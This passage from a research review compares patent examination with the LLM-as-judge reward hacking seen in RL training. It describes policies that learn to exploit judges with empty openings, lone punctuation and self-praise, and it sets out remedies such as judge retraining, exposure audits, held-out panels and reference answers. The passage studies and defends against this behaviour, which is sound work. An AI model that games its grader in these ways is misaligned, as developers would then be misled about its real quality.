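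Dropout probably helps by making narrow advantages unreliable. Suppose one answer beats the others by 1 point on a single criterion, and another beats them by 0.1 points on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being ignored, both answers lead by 0.5 points on average. But the standard deviation of the lead is 0.5 points for the first answer and 0.16 for the second, so training gets a steadier signal from broad improvements. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

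Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward a tidy summary, dropping half the list at random removes all three only 12.5 percent of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group removes all three half the time, and this improved results in both subjects and at every model size. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate good answers from bad. On medical questions it did worse than leaving the list alone, perhaps because it gave more weight to criteria that the policy was already exploiting.

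Developers can also replace the reward model between rounds of training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that exploitation diminished with each new reward model, though the improvement leveled off after about three rounds. Restarting the policy from the original model each time was the most robust method, probably because a restarted policy does not keep behavior it learned from an earlier grader.

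Changing the judge during training is not enough to prevent the policy from exploiting it. In Rentschler and Roberts's main experiment, the judge was the current version of the policy, so it changed at every step, but the policy still learned to exploit it.

### Hardening the judge

Patent offices try to improve examiners by training them and giving them more time. Zhao and colleagues retrained their judges on bad answers. They had a model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labeled it incorrect. A typical example was a statement that "we need to find" some quantity. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and fine-tuned two Qwen models on the whole set.

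Zhao and colleagues then tested the judges on the ten empty answers that had fooled other models, none of which appeared in the new training examples. The average share of empty answers accepted, and the worst result for any one phrase on any set of questions, were:

| Judge with 7 billion parameters | Average | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original Qwen model | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| After training on the 160,000 ordinary answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
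| After training on those and the 20,000 openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary training as a judge therefore produced most of the improvement in the average, and the openings mainly helped with the worst cases. The judge retrained with the openings agreed with human graders about as well as the one without them (a kappa of 0.90 against 0.91), so it had not simply become stricter.

The retrained judge handled bare punctuation well even though its extra examples were all sentences, so it had learned more than a list of phrases. But punctuation and opening phrases are a narrow range of faults, and the results come from submitting fixed phrases to the judge, not from training a policy that could search for new ones. The best evidence that a robust judge remains robust when a policy is trained against it comes from Lyu and colleagues, whose policies never exploited the one judge that rejected nearly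 all of their 14 patterns.

A simpler way to harden a judge is to leave the question out of the grading prompt, so that the judge gets only the policy's answer and the reference answer. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the larger Qwen judge's acceptance of empty answers fell from 88 percent to zero on grade-school math, but only from 62 to 50 percent on general reasoning questions. The change does not make a judge safe, because Lyu and colleagues also left the question out for several of their judges, and their policies exploited at least three of these.

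More time to think had mixed effects. Zhao and colleagues let judges reason in writing before deciding and took the majority of five verdicts. The 72-billion-parameter judge then accepted 51 percent of empty answers, down from 67, but the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 40 percent, up from 13. The smaller judge's result differs from the patent record, in which examiners with less time granted more. One explanation is that an examiner uses extra time to search for reasons to refuse, while a small model that reasons about an empty answer may supply the missing solution itself and then accept it.

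Raising a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is not enough to prevent exploitation either. When Liu and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter judge detailed criteria for each request, its agreement with their standard judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but policies exploited it much as before.

### Checking before training

Frakes and Wasserman wanted the patent office to concentrate its checks on the examiners who grant most often. An exposure audit also helps developers focus on where errors are likely, but it considers the submitter as well as the grader. A developer writes an example of each known kind of faulty answer and submits each example to the judge as the answer to a few hundred problems, recording how often the judge accepts it. The developer also samples the untrained policy's answers to see how often it produces each kind, and determines the exposure from these two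 rates.

Lyu and colleagues used 14 examples and 471 problems to audit the judges, which gave about 6,600 verdicts per judge. They also used 4,000 answers from each starting policy, about 5 percent of the number one training run produces. All their audits together took about 12 hours on a single modest GPU, out of 242 GPU hours for the whole study.

In their main runs, the first pattern the policy exploited never started below 1.92 rewarded answers per step. They set this threshold with four judges, and it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with three other judges. The threshold does not apply to patterns that later replaced the first one, which had started as low as 0.89.

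A sample of 4,000 answers is large enough for short runs. If a pattern never appears in the sample, its true rate is very likely below 3 in 4,000. Even a judge that always accepted the pattern would then reward at most 0.19 such answers per step. By Lyu and colleagues' timing rule, exploitation would begin no earlier than about step 1,450. Their runs ended long before that, but a commercial run could continue past it. The audit also covers only patterns that someone has thought of.

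An audit can help a developer choose a judge. One Qwen judge accepted a lone opening brace as the answer to 85 percent of problems. A newer Qwen model accepted none of the 14 examples more than 1.5 percent of the time, rates so low that Lyu and colleagues decided not to train against it. Replacing the judge is probably safer than adding a rule against its worst pattern. Blocking a pattern the policy had been exploiting delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

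Judges that wrongly reject good answers need a different audit. Yue and Vance recommend having the judge grade answers that the untrained model gives almost every time, then counting rejections by type of question. A low count is a good sign, because when judges rejected at most two of the twelve correct answers about former states, the policy lost at most 12 percent of the capitals it knew in that category.

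### Checking during and after training

The second review of business-method patents had another examiner look at each allowance. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked a training judge in a similar way, with a panel of three leading models from different companies that gave no reward. Every 25 steps they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as satisfied and calculated

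exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / all newly credited criteria

with each criterion counted by its weight. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate on medical questions rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With gpt-oss-120b, a much stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. These are minimum figures, because one panel member's approval is enough for a criterion not to count.

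A stronger judge thus greatly reduces exploitation, but its remaining errors were of the same kinds as the weaker judge's, in nearly the same proportions. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or just touched on the right topic. A panel that uses the same criteria also cannot detect a fault in them. Even when the stronger judge was used in training, judges with the list of criteria preferred the trained policy, while judges without the list preferred the original model, which was more accurate and concise.

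Public benchmarks that use an AI judge can also fail to reveal exploitation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a policy that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, while a policy trained without the bonus for self-praise scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy scored higher, with 10.5 against 8.5. The policies of Liu and colleagues that fooled the Arena-Hard judge are a more extreme case.

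Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the grading criteria in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without them:

gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and criteria)]

The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write, unprompted, what it would write if it knew the criteria. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end, so it showed no sign of a problem. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, though four runs are few and the gap does not show what went wrong.

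Stopping training at the first sign of exploitation may be too early. In 33 of 42 runs by Wang, exploitation began before the policy's accuracy on its training problems peaked.

Measured detection rates depend heavily on the task. *EvilGenie* (2025) used GPT-5 to detect cheating on programming-contest problems. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. Other researchers have had less success with larger programs. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judges looked for cheating in machine-learning tasks and agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. Each judge matched 19 of 25 clear human labels, which came mostly from difficult cases. In 5 of the 23 cases where the judges agreed with each other, people disagreed with them.

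Human spot checks of an AI judge are reliable only if the sample is representative. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a team that adjusted a judge's instructions until it matched human labels 80 percent of the time on 15 software projects. On the full set of 54 projects, the same judge matched human labels 52 percent of the time. The labels used to adjust a judge therefore cannot be used to measure its accuracy.

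Finding a rare fault also requires reading many outputs. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, a reader needs about 60 random outputs if it affects 5 percent of them, and about 200 if it affects 1.5 percent, roughly the share of former-state capitals in Yue and Vance's test questions. Seeing it once may not be enough to recognize it, because a single "I don't know" looks like ordinary caution.

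Giving the judge reference answers produced the best result for the effort. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long run but showed the judge the correct answer for some prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers for 10 percent of prompts and declined only slightly when it had them for 1 percent. The policy could not distinguish the prompts that had an answer attached, so it could not behave differently on them.

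This is the sharpest difference from the patent record, where appeals and later challenges also reach only a few decisions but barely narrow the gap between examiners. One reason may be that appeals and challenges correct the examiner, who often learns little from them, while the reference answers penalize the policy directly. The reward formula may also have helped. When the judge's confidence in "Yes" rises from 90 to 99 percent, the logarithmic reward increases by only 0.1, but a fall from 90 to 1 percent lowers it by 4.5. A few confident rejections can therefore outweigh many small gains. With yes-or-no rewards, a 1 percent share of reference answers might not be enough, and nobody seems to have tested this.

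### Doing without an outside judge

Patent offices have nothing like a policy that grades itself. Yue and Vance's method uses an answer as the key if at least 20 of the untrained model's 32 samples agree on it. This is nearly as good as a real answer key and takes little compute. It requires 24,000 short answers in total, whereas a judge may have to give more than 30,000 verdicts in every run.

The method reinforces errors that the model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong capital 25 times out of 32, training treats that answer as correct and makes the error more frequent. How often this happens depends on how many answers must match before the model is right half the time. That number was between 8 and 23 for five of the six combinations of model and question set, so a threshold of 20 matching answers was reasonable. For Qwen on one set of trivia questions, the number was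 29. With a threshold of 20, Qwen learned to answer nearly everything, and raising the threshold to 27 solved the problem. A developer needs some questions with known answers to find the right threshold, so the method still requires some labels.

Making the key before training also matters, because a persuasive wrong answer then gains no advantage. Rentschler and Roberts's policy graded itself too, but its answers could influence the verdict as training went on. A fixed key requires answers short enough to match, though, which excludes essays and most advice, and it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. On average, policies trained on their own votes scored 2 points lower than those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, and 3.1 points lower than those whose judge saw the reference answer.

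### The two records compared

The patent and court studies mostly measured grants and filings, while the AI experiments measured the gap between a policy's reward and its real quality. The last column therefore compares only the direction and rough strength of the effects.

| Patent or court remedy | AI counterpart | Effect in patents or courts | Effect in AI | Strength of evidence | Do the records agree? |
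|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three examiners per case | Ensemble or jury | Not measured | Reduces separate errors; shared quirks survive | Good for AI, none for patents | Unknown |
| Random assignment | Random judges or criteria | Waco filings fell by at least half | Dropping criteria slowed the decline | Good for courts; one AI study, none on whole judges | **No:** much weaker in AI |
| More examination time | Reasoning before the verdict | Examiners with less time grant more | Helped a large judge, hurt a small one | Good for patents, limited for AI | **No:** more time can make a judge more lenient |
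| Examiner training | Retraining on faulty answers | Not measured separately | Empty answers almost never pass | Good on fixed tests, weak for training | Unknown |
| Extra review for one patent class | Blocking one faulty pattern | Some applicants drafted around it | Policy switched patterns within 20 steps | Weak in both | Yes |
| Checks aimed at lenient examiners | Exposure audit | Proposed, not tested | Identified the first exploited pattern in 18 of 18 runs | Good, but for one small model with planted patterns | Unknown |
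| Second examiner checks grants | Held-out judge | Fewer allowances reopened | Finds one judge's quirks, misses shared ones | Weak for patents, good for AI | Partly |
| Appeals and challenges in a few cases | Reference answers for a few prompts | Differences between examiners barely narrow | 1 percent of prompts largely prevented collapse | Moderate for patents; one AI study | **No:** much stronger in AI |
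| None | Model's own majority answer | None | Close to an answer key if the threshold is right | One large study of short answers | Not comparable |
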